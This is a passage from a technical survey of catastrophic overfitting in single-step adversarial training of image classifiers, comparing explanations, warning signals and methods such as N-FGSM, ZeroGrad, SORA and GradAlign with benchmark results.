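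They then tested which information each network used, by giving test images the pattern of a wrong class or no pattern at all. These networks had a budget of 6/255 and patterns of strength 8/255:

- After ordinary training, the network relied on the patterns and was no better than chance on the original images.
- After PGD training, it used both the patterns and the images.
- After FGSM training, it used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed. From then on it relied on the patterns.

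Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss, measured as the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but climbed to 100 times the PGD value under FGSM. They conjecture that a network needs some curvature to combine the easy patterns with the harder content of the images, which would explain the early rise. To test this, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, leaving nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and no run collapsed at any of the settings they had tried before.

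In their account, the network becomes more non-linear in order to learn robust features, and at some point this non-linearity makes FGSM ineffective. Without an effective attack, training no longer requires the harder features, and the network returns to the easy ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports something similar on unaltered data, where a collapsing network almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

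The experiments show that easy features can cause a collapse, but not that they cause the collapses on ordinary data. The best evidence that they do is that curvature follows the same course on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Removing fine detail from the images at that budget also raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, but at 16/255 it stayed at 0.0%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take this to mean that fine detail is only part of the problem.

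### A trigger in the perturbation

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that single-step training adds such patterns to its own training data, with a pattern typical of the class hidden in each perturbation. This would be a form of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found in FGSM training.

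To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty raised FGSM-RS's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76%, while its final clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%. The penalty also prevented the collapse with a second network, on CIFAR-100, and with another single-step method.

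Backdoor defences also helped. One epoch of training on clean images let adversarial training resume in collapsed networks, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to recur. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and that penalising these weights kept training stable. This finding resembles the earlier observation that the Laplace filter's weights kept growing, but it is harder to reconcile with Pan's finding that the damage is spread widely.

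The weakest part of Zhao and colleagues' case is their own analysis of the perturbations. In a healthy network, perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart. After the collapse they overlapped completely, though they should have been easy to separate if they carried an obvious class label. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. The penalty may also work for another reason, since it changes how the network's gradients behave in general.

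### Weight drift

Pan studied the collapse by examining the network's weights instead of the images. He retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved two networks every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with their exponential moving average (EMA). Across three seeds, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged network's accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. A rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches.

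He then took 12 pairs of networks from around the collapse and moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights w:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At each point, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and the collapsed network's loss was no lower than the averaged network's. On the six paths that ended in collapsed networks, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, mostly after α passed 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so gradient descent does little to bring them back.

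With Pan's decay of 0.9995, the most recent 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average, so the averaged network could hardly collapse within 75 batches. Longer records are more informative. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

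The training loss is also less flat than a change of 7.5% suggests. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which lowers the target for the correct class below 100%. In its usual form, this keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for a perfect network, while uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those values. And because each path starts from averaged weights, which often have a lower loss than the weights they average, the test doesn't rule out that the current weights lowered their own loss by collapsing.

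Pan also tracked 1,000 validation images individually. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable 100 or more batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins between the score of the correct class and the next highest score, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* had found a related pattern when training on different subsets of CIFAR-10: as the step size grew, training collapsed first on subsets of images with large gradients. The two patterns may well be the same, since the cross-entropy gradient tends to be larger for images that the network is less sure about.

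### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Lost gradient alignment, distortion along the attack direction and epsilon overfitting are different measurements of the same curvature in the loss. The easy-feature explanation gives a reason for this curvature, and the line search describes the accompanying change in the weights. The explanations make different predictions on two points.

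Explanations differ on how a collapsed network classifies images perturbed by FGSM. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, it relies on easy features in the image and the perturbation has become meaningless, so accuracy under FGSM should be close to clean accuracy. According to Zhao and colleagues, the perturbation itself helps the network, so accuracy under FGSM should be higher. Kim and colleagues' figures support the second explanation. When they applied FGSM only to images that the collapsed networks already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.5% on clean images. When they applied it to all images, accuracy rose to 95.1%. The attack therefore caused almost no errors and corrected roughly two thirds of the existing ones, which would be hard to do unless the perturbation conveyed the label. However, these figures describe networks long after the collapse. Easy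 features could still start the collapse, with the perturbation coming to convey the label once the attack has stopped doing harm.

The other question is whether collapsing lowers the training loss. It should if the collapse is a shortcut. If the collapse is aimless drift, the loss should barely change and the timing should be largely random. Pan's line search supports drift, but several other findings suggest a push in one direction. His three runs collapsed within two epochs of one another, and accuracy on the training attack rises sharply at the same moment. Networks that Zhao and colleagues had repaired tended to collapse again. Pan concludes that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average of the weights too, and his remedy of resetting the weights to their average fails there. He expects unbiased drift only in methods that penalize differences between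 the network's clean and adversarial outputs, but he ran the line search on plain FGSM training.

### Warning signs

The obvious metrics are of little use for monitoring collapse. Clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack both improve while it happens. Pan tested standard statistical signs of an approaching transition on once-per-epoch measurements, and they gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs. A growing gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't reliable either, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

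Measurements within an epoch do better. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. The drawback is that someone has to run PGD to measure it. *SORA* proposes a cheaper signal called PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient that produced the attack step and the gradient at the finished adversarial example. Training already computes the first of these, and the second only requires extending the weight update's backward pass by one layer, to the pixels. For a small step of size α in direction v, *SORA* derives

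$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where g is the gradient at the start of the step, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of Hv at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient sideways along the step. In one CIFAR-10 run, both PertAlign and gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3,825. Fifty batches is enough for a program to react automatically, though not for a person watching a chart.

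Weak attacks can miss the collapse. After the collapse in Pan's runs, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 but fell sharply under PGD-10. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with added patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found collapsed networks that resisted even PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed the collapse. In another of Pan's runs, which used his own method, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% on the validation images and the cosine showed no sign of collapse throughout, but accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6% on the test images. He suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, but the run remains hard to explain.

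## Better noise, starting points and step sizes

The accounts of catastrophic overfitting agree that the single step stops finding harmful perturbations once the loss is no longer close to linear in the input. Several groups have therefore tried to fix this by changing where the step starts, which pixels it moves or how far it goes. Most of these methods keep FGSM-RS's two passes per update, so they add little computation, although some need a lot of memory.

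### N-FGSM: wider noise and no clipping

In FGSM-RS, the noise and the gradient step share one perturbation budget, so wider noise weakens the attack by causing more of the step to be clipped. For a pixel with a positive gradient and a step of ε, clipping leaves on average three quarters of the step if the noise is uniform between −ε and ε. If the noise is twice as wide, clipping leaves only half on average, and for a quarter of these pixels the step makes no difference after clipping.

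De Jorge and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating the noise as data augmentation, like the random crops that most training programs already apply. The attack then starts from the noisy image and belongs around that image, so there is no reason to clip it to a range around the clean one. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Draw noise η for every pixel, uniformly between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε.
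2. Run one pass on x + η to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel of the noisy image by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, without clipping the result to the budget.
4. Run a second pass on this image and update the weights.

At a budget of 8/255, the finished perturbation can reach 24/255, three times the largest change that the test attacks may make.

The method needs both the wider noise and the removal of clipping. When de Jorge and colleagues put the clipping back, robust accuracy dropped, and it dropped further as they widened the noise. Without clipping but with noise only as wide as the budget, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. With no noise, training collapsed even with large steps, so larger perturbations alone don't prevent collapse.

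Wide noise also reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because moving an image in a random direction changes the loss much less than moving it the same distance along the gradient. But training on noise alone gave no significant robustness to larger attacks.

It is less clear why the noise prevents collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images after training with the noise and found none of the distortion seen with FGSM and FGSM-RS, so the noise seems to smooth the loss. They also measured how varied each image's perturbations were over several epochs, by counting the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. Before any collapse, N-FGSM's perturbations were the most varied and plain FGSM's were among the least. But after FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, their perturbations became much more varied than those of networks that had not collapsed. Varied perturbations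 may therefore help prevent collapse, but a network that produces them may already have collapsed.

#### Where N-FGSM works and where it fails

With suitable settings, N-FGSM avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at every budget de Jorge and colleagues tried, up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. Even PGD-2, which needs an extra pass, collapsed at the larger budgets. N-FGSM also avoided collapse on a much longer training schedule, though ordinary robust overfitting then reduced its robustness somewhat. Its gap to PGD-10 grows with the budget, so it doesn't replace longer attacks.

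De Jorge and colleagues had to widen the default noise to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, they needed 4ε noise on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and shorter steps on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

Noise and random starts help little where plain FGSM doesn't collapse. On ImageNet at 4/255, N-FGSM reached 26.28% robust accuracy, compared with 25.86% for FGSM and 25.12% for FGSM-RS. At 2/255, plain FGSM was slightly ahead, with 38.21% compared with 38.07% for N-FGSM.

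*SORA* reports the clearest failure, in tests of single-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. At 8/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90%. Halving its step size raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. Someone with a new dataset would therefore have to search for the right settings, and each additional run reduces the compute saved by using a single-step method.

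### ZeroGrad and MultiGrad: leaving out unreliable pixels

FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, however small its gradient. A pixel with a gradient of 0.0001 moves by +ε, and if the next weight update changes the gradient to −0.0001, it moves by −ε instead, although the pixel hardly affects the loss either way.

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that these reversals cause catastrophic overfitting. Because the attack depends on the weights, the full derivative of the training loss has two parts:

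$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, x+\delta(\theta)) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L$$

The second part is infinite wherever a pixel's gradient crosses zero, because the sign function jumps there. The two parts must cancel at a minimum of the loss, so the first part, which determines the weight update, would have to become huge as well.

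This argument's weak point is that training programs hold δ fixed and never compute the second part, so training doesn't push the weights towards values where the two parts cancel. The measurements are more convincing. In a CIFAR-10 run that collapsed, Golgooni and colleagues saw an unusually large change in the weights and a jump in the perturbations of a fixed minibatch, both in the same epoch as the collapse. When they left out the 35% of pixel values with the smallest gradients, the perturbations no longer jumped. The large weight change could still be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

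*SORA* gives another reason to distrust small gradients. A pixel's contribution to the loss depends on both slope and curvature. When the slope is small, even slight downward curvature can outweigh it, so that a full step lowers the loss the attack is meant to raise.

#### The two algorithms

ZeroGrad is FGSM-RS with a step of 2ε, except that it skips the fraction q of each image's pixel values that have the smallest gradients. The skipped values stay at their random starting points. The others all end at the edge of the budget, because a step of 2ε reaches it from any starting point. Skipping the small gradients weakens the attack very little. If the loss is linear and the gradient is (3, −1, 0.01), skipping the third value gives up 0.01ε of a possible 4.01ε increase in the loss.

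MultiGrad tests directly whether gradients are reliable, since small ones aren't necessarily unreliable. It computes the gradient at several random starting points, usually three, and changes only the pixels whose gradients have the same sign at every point. Golgooni and colleagues report average perturbation sizes that imply about 89% of pixel values passed this test in the second epoch on CIFAR-10, and about 77% in the 52nd.

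The comparison of both methods used a budget of 8/255 and 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table shows FGSM-RS with a shorter step than usual on CIFAR-100 (ε) and SVHN (0.875ε). FGSM-RS collapsed on CIFAR-100 with the usual step.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 23.78% | 38.73% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% | 39.42% | 22.6 |
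| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% | 43.66% | 43.9 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 26.72% | 47.28% | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 26.79% | 52.08% | 124.2 |

ZeroGrad improves on FGSM-RS with almost no extra computation. MultiGrad is harder to justify, since PGD-2 is faster and more robust on all three datasets. MultiGrad's one advantage is that several processors can compute its gradients at the same time, whereas each PGD step depends on the previous one.

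Choosing q is the hard part of using ZeroGrad. Training can collapse if q is too low, but raising it more than necessary reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 48.00% at q = 0.3 to 45.98% at q = 0.5. Golgooni and colleagues used 0.35 for CIFAR-10, 0.45 for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for SVHN, where they suspect that the large backgrounds around the digits produce many tiny gradients. They suggest starting with a low q and, if training collapses, returning to a saved checkpoint and raising it. This kept a CIFAR-10 run going for 100 epochs, but its best robust accuracy was only 42.27%.

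On SVHN, ZeroGrad's robust accuracy drops from 39.42% under PGD to 30.07% under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure overstates its robustness. MultiGrad's accuracy drops less, from 43.66% to 38.20%.

Later tests found more failures. In *SORA*, a WideResNet-28-10 trained using ZeroGrad with q = 0.35 had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, ZeroGrad reached at most 16.42% accuracy under PGD-10 across five values of q between 0.35 and 0.9. MultiGrad succeeded with the WideResNet but collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 16/255.

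### Perturbations remembered from earlier epochs

Single-step training uses each image again in every epoch. The network usually changes only a little between epochs, so the image's last perturbation is probably still harmful and a new step can improve on it. If each new step starts from the last perturbation, the image undergoes something like a multi-step attack over several epochs, although each epoch computes only one step. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* proposes ATTA, which relies on this reuse. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) proposes a similar method called SIM-Adv.

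In each epoch, SIM-Adv takes the saved version of an image, moves every pixel by ε/n₁ in the direction of its gradient's sign, clips the result to the budget, trains on it and saves it. After n₂ epochs, it starts again from the unmodified image. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 10, which gives steps of 4/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget in the second epoch, and the steps in the other eight epochs can correct pixels that moved the wrong way.

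Liu and colleagues based this design on two measurements of ordinary iterative attacks. Dividing the budget into more than about five steps hardly made the attacks stronger, and intermediate examples were already harmful enough to be worth training on. They chose n₂ larger than n₁ so that the network would train for most epochs on perturbations that have had time to reach the edge of the allowed range.

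On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv reached 77.21% clean accuracy and 43.69% under a 20-step attack. Training with a seven-step attack gave 80.83% and 46.77% but took 111,373 seconds, compared with 26,692 for SIM-Adv. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, SIM-Adv reached 92.55% under a 40-step attack, compared with 93.83% for iterative training and 1.56% for Free-10. Free-m takes only full-budget steps, which may be too coarse for a budget that large.

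Liu and colleagues tested only one perturbation budget per dataset and used no gradient-free attacks. Their results therefore don't show whether remembered perturbations prevent collapse at larger budgets, or how well SIM-Adv would do under AutoAttack.

#### Better starts and what they store

Data augmentation complicates all these methods. If the program shifts or flips an image differently in each epoch, a saved perturbation no longer lines up with it. ATTA therefore reverses the shift and flip before saving a perturbation, and applies the new shift and flip when reusing it.

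FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, also starts the attack from earlier perturbations. Its variant FGSM-MEP also keeps a running sum of each image's past gradient signs, in which older signs count for less, and uses it to choose the next starting point, so one misleading gradient has less influence. FGSM-PGI adds a penalty for changes in the network's output between the starting point and the finished adversarial example, so its results don't measure the benefit of the starting point alone.

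Storing a perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 0.6 GB, or 1.2 GB with gradient history. For ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the perturbations alone would take about 770 GB, far more than a graphics processor can hold.

FGSM-UAP uses much less memory than saving a perturbation for every image, because it starts from universal perturbations, which many images share. One perturbation for all of CIFAR-10 takes 12 kilobytes, and one for each class takes about 120. A shared starting point fits each image less closely, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because a per-image perturbation saved without undoing the augmentation also has to work on many shifted and flipped versions of its image.

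Zhao and colleagues' backdoor experiments suggest that single-step perturbations carry hidden label information. If so, initializing new perturbations from old ones could pass that information on. LIET, the 2025 method that came close to PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, tries to remove label information during training.

### Step sizes that depend on the gradient

A fixed step is safe only if the loss is nearly linear along the whole step, and how far the loss stays nearly linear depends on the image. Kim and colleagues account for this by checking several points along each step, but their method needs several extra forward computations, and De Jorge and colleagues found that it still collapsed in some settings. *SORA* cites two other ways to choose the step, one using reinforcement learning and the other using the similarity between an image's random noise and its gradient.

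ATAS, the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, builds on ATTA and gives shorter steps to images with large gradients, which tend to collapse first. For each image, it keeps a running average v of the squared length of the gradient and sets

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v}}$$

The recommended settings are c = 0.01 and γ = 0.02ε. With these settings, an image whose gradient is almost zero gets a step of nearly 2ε. The step is ε when the square root of v is 0.01, and a fifth of ε when the square root is 0.09.

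These short steps keep clean accuracy high but make the attack weak. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATAS had 87.25% clean accuracy and 37.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, about five points below FGSM-RS. It also failed to prevent collapse at larger budgets, averaging only 12.08% accuracy under PGD-10 at 12/255. Because it stores data for every training image, it ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

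### SORA: a step size from two existing gradients

SORA chooses the step size by measuring how much the loss has curved along recent steps. It uses the same two gradients as the PertAlign cosine, the warning signal from the previous section, and they take almost no extra computation. The first, g, gives the attack its direction, and the second, g′, is taken at the finished adversarial example.

The step rule doesn't use the cosine itself. Let p be the sign of g, and suppose that the loss along this direction is a quadratic curve with second derivatives H:

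$$L(x+\alpha p) = L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^\top H p$$

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g, which is the slope at the start of the step. The slope at the end is p·g′. On a quadratic curve the slope changes at a constant rate, so these two values are enough to find where it reaches zero, which is the top of the curve:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

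If r is 1, the slope hasn't changed and the loss looks linear, so the best step is the longest allowed. If r is negative, the step has gone past a peak in the loss.

The bent two-pixel loss from the first section shows the rule at work:

$$L = 1 + 3\delta_1 - 40\delta_1^2 - \delta_2$$

At the unmodified image, g is (3, −1), so ‖g‖₁ = 4 and p = (1, −1). A full FGSM step of 0.1 ends at (0.1, −0.1), where the gradient is (−5, −1) and the slope along p is −5 + 1 = −4. The ratio r is therefore −1, and the rule gives a step size of 0.1/2 = 0.05. This step raises the loss to 1.1, the highest value in that direction, while the full step leaves it at 1.0. PGD reaches 1.15 because it can also change direction.

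#### The training procedure

Using this rule exactly would take an additional pass, because a program has to finish a step before it can measure r. SORA avoids the pass by applying what it measures on one batch to later batches:

1. Draw a random start η, with every entry between −ε and ε, and compute g at x + η.
2. For every pixel value, draw a separate step size between 0 and α\*, and move the pixel by that amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid pixel range.
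3. Run the second pass, which gives both the weight gradient and g′, and update the weights.
4. Set α\* for the next batch from the running average v of r: $\alpha^* = \min\big(2\varepsilon,\; 0.02/(1-v)\big)$, or 2ε if v is 1 or more.
5. Update the average: $v \leftarrow 0.95\,v + 0.05\,r$.

Suppose v is 0.60 at a budget of 8/255. The next batch then gets α\* = 0.02/0.40 = 0.050, or about 12.8/255. If the current batch has ‖g‖₁ = 4 and an end slope of 0.8, r is 0.2 and v falls to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58. The batch after next gets a maximum step of 0.02/0.42 = 0.048, or about 12.1/255. Since the program draws each pixel's step between zero and this maximum, the average step is about 6/255.

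In the theory, the numerator is the length of the step just taken, but the practical rule replaces it with the constant 0.02. In the two-pixel example, the practical rule would give 0.02/2 = 0.01, a fifth of the best step size. The rule still shortens the steps when the loss curves more, but it doesn't find the best step size.

The cap at 2ε also often keeps the rule from having any effect. At 8/255, the rule shortens the steps only when v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. SORA's CIFAR-10 results therefore come from its noise and random step sizes, which make it very similar to N-FGSM. Its perturbations are somewhat smaller than N-FGSM's, with a mean square of about 1.67ε² per pixel rather than 2.33ε².

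On PathMNIST, by contrast, the step size changed constantly, and the adaptive rule accounted for most of the robustness. The method omits clipping to the budget, and adding it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 34.08%.

#### Results with fixed settings

*SORA* compares 15 training methods on six datasets and several kinds of network, keeping SORA's settings fixed throughout. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except on TissueMNIST (grayscale images of kidney cells), where it is 3/255.

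| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.48% | 0.00% | 14.95% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05% | 20.81% | 14.86% | 1.21% | 0.01% |
| MultiGrad | 43.33% | 21.45% | 15.26% | 24.94% | 15.92% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 15.77% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| ATAS | 37.25% | 17.17% | – | 0.94% | 0.00% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 15.38% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
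| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | – | 50.70% | 48.56% |

On the three sets of ordinary photographs, N-FGSM is slightly more robust than SORA, while SORA has 0.6 to 1.3 points higher clean accuracy. The methods differ much more on the medical images. MultiGrad's results on TissueMNIST depended on the random seed, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. SORA is the only single-step method in the table that worked on all five datasets.

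SORA's fixed settings are less universal than they sound, because the researchers tuned them on PathMNIST. They chose the numerator 0.02 and the averaging rate 0.05 there because these settings had little effect on CIFAR. On PathMNIST, raising the numerator to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%, and lowering the averaging rate to 0.02 cut it to 35.84%. The datasets on which they did no tuning are fairer tests, and these include TissueMNIST and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In a single run on the ImageNet subset, SORA reached 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.38% and 15.52% for N-FGSM.

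SORA also kept its lead over N-FGSM on PathMNIST with three other convolutional networks, reaching 31.7% to 38.9% under AutoAttack. It trailed N-FGSM in two harder settings on ordinary photographs. With a WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 14.31% under AutoAttack to N-FGSM's 16.58%, and on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 it reached 27.12% under PGD-10 to N-FGSM's 29.23%. Its clean accuracy was about six points higher than N-FGSM's in both settings.

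Small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, seem less prone to collapse. On CIFAR-10, a transformer trained with plain FGSM did not collapse, and its 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same as SORA's 21.71%. On PathMNIST, SORA reached 25.74%, while FGSM, FGSM-RS, ZeroGrad, MultiGrad and N-FGSM all stayed below 10%. PGD-2, which uses one more pass per update, reached 43.09%.

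## Loss penalties and weight averaging

Better noise and step sizes make a single attack step more effective when the loss is curved. Other methods add a penalty to the training objective to keep the loss from curving. Some penalties keep the gradient steady around each image, some keep the network's outputs steady under attack, and some keep the loss steady as training goes on. A last group of methods leaves the objective unchanged and averages the network's weights over time.

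### Keeping the gradient steady

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure of gradient alignment into a penalty called GradAlign. The network trains on plain FGSM perturbations δ with the loss

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

where η is a random shift within the budget and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the loss is linear, the penalty is zero. For the bent two-pixel loss, whose average alignment was 0.46, it averages 0.54.

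The penalty is slow because it contains a gradient, ∇ₓL, which already takes a backward pass to compute. To find how the weights affect that gradient, the program has to record the backward pass and differentiate through it too, which is called double backpropagation. GradAlign does this for two gradients per image, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

GradAlign keeps training stable at perturbation budgets where other single-step methods of the time failed. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it reached 28.88% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with zero for FGSM-RS and 33.24% for PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's figure fell to 20.56%. Training didn't collapse at 32/255 either, though clean accuracy was only 23%. The strength λ needs little tuning. Any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy at 16/255, but some runs collapsed at much smaller values.

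GradAlign helps little when collapse is unlikely. At 8/255, PGD-2 was slightly more robust than single-step training with GradAlign (48.43% against 47.58%) and needed about half the computation. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 didn't help at 8/255, but at 16/255, where PGD-2 often collapses, it raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with two older gradient penalties. One penalizes the squared length of the gradient, and the other, CURE, penalizes the squared difference between the gradients at the image and at its FGSM example. Both worked at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.38%, while the length penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. A network can reduce either penalty by shrinking its gradients without making the loss more linear. GradAlign depends only on the gradients' directions, so shrinking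 the gradients doesn't reduce it.

ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for linearity without computing gradients of gradients. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget, picks a point between them, and penalizes the squared error

$$\big(L(x_c) - (1-t)\,L(x_a) - t\,L(x_b)\big)^2, \qquad x_c = (1-t)\,x_a + t\,x_b$$

with t drawn at random between 0 and 1. On a straight line, the loss at the middle point is the weighted average of the losses at the ends. For the bent loss, the perturbations (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) give losses of 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.6, but the loss halfway between them is 1.0. The penalty is therefore 0.4², or 0.16.

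ELLE took 2,943 seconds in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 5,612 for GradAlign, but its results varied widely between seeds. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. One run probably collapsed, since those figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a related penalty on the error of FGSM's linear approximation, combined with a rescaled step.

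*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent a collapse in single-step training but wasn't necessary.

### Keeping the outputs steady

Niu and colleagues tested which parts of GradAlign matter. They first compared outputs instead of gradients. Their method, LogitAlign, attacks both an image and a noisy copy of it, and penalizes the difference between the network's predictions for the two results. It took about half as long as GradAlign and was slightly more robust. They then dropped the penalty and trained only on the attacked noisy copy, which worked about as well and reached 29.40% at 16/255. Noise alone evidently provides much of GradAlign's benefit, with almost no added computation.

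#### GAT and NuAT

Output penalties can still add robustness beyond preventing a collapse. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced guided adversarial training (GAT), which penalizes the squared distance between the class probabilities p for the clean and the attacked image:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

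The ordinary loss applies to the clean image, so the robustness has to come from the penalty, as in TRADES. In every other update, GAT also adds the squared distance to the loss that the attack tries to increase. The distance's gradient gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved, which steers the step towards a nearby class. The attack needs a random start because this gradient is zero at the clean image.

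On a ResNet-18, GAT reached 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.12% for FGSM-RS, 44.57% for PGD training and 48.75% for TRADES. GAT's advantage over FGSM-RS was 7 points under 500-step PGD but only 4 under AutoAttack, so the PGD results somewhat overstate it.

The same group's 2021 method, NuAT, compares outputs for a whole minibatch at once. It puts the output differences in a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and penalizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how large the differences are along one of several perpendicular directions.

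With this norm, NuAT penalizes an attack more when it changes the outputs for different images in different directions. Pan describes the norm the opposite way, as penalizing differences that concentrate in a few directions. Suppose that an attack changes the outputs for two images by (1, 0) and (1, 0). The matrix of these changes has one nonzero singular value, √2, so the norm is about 1.41. If the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the norm is 2, although the sum of squares is the same in both cases.

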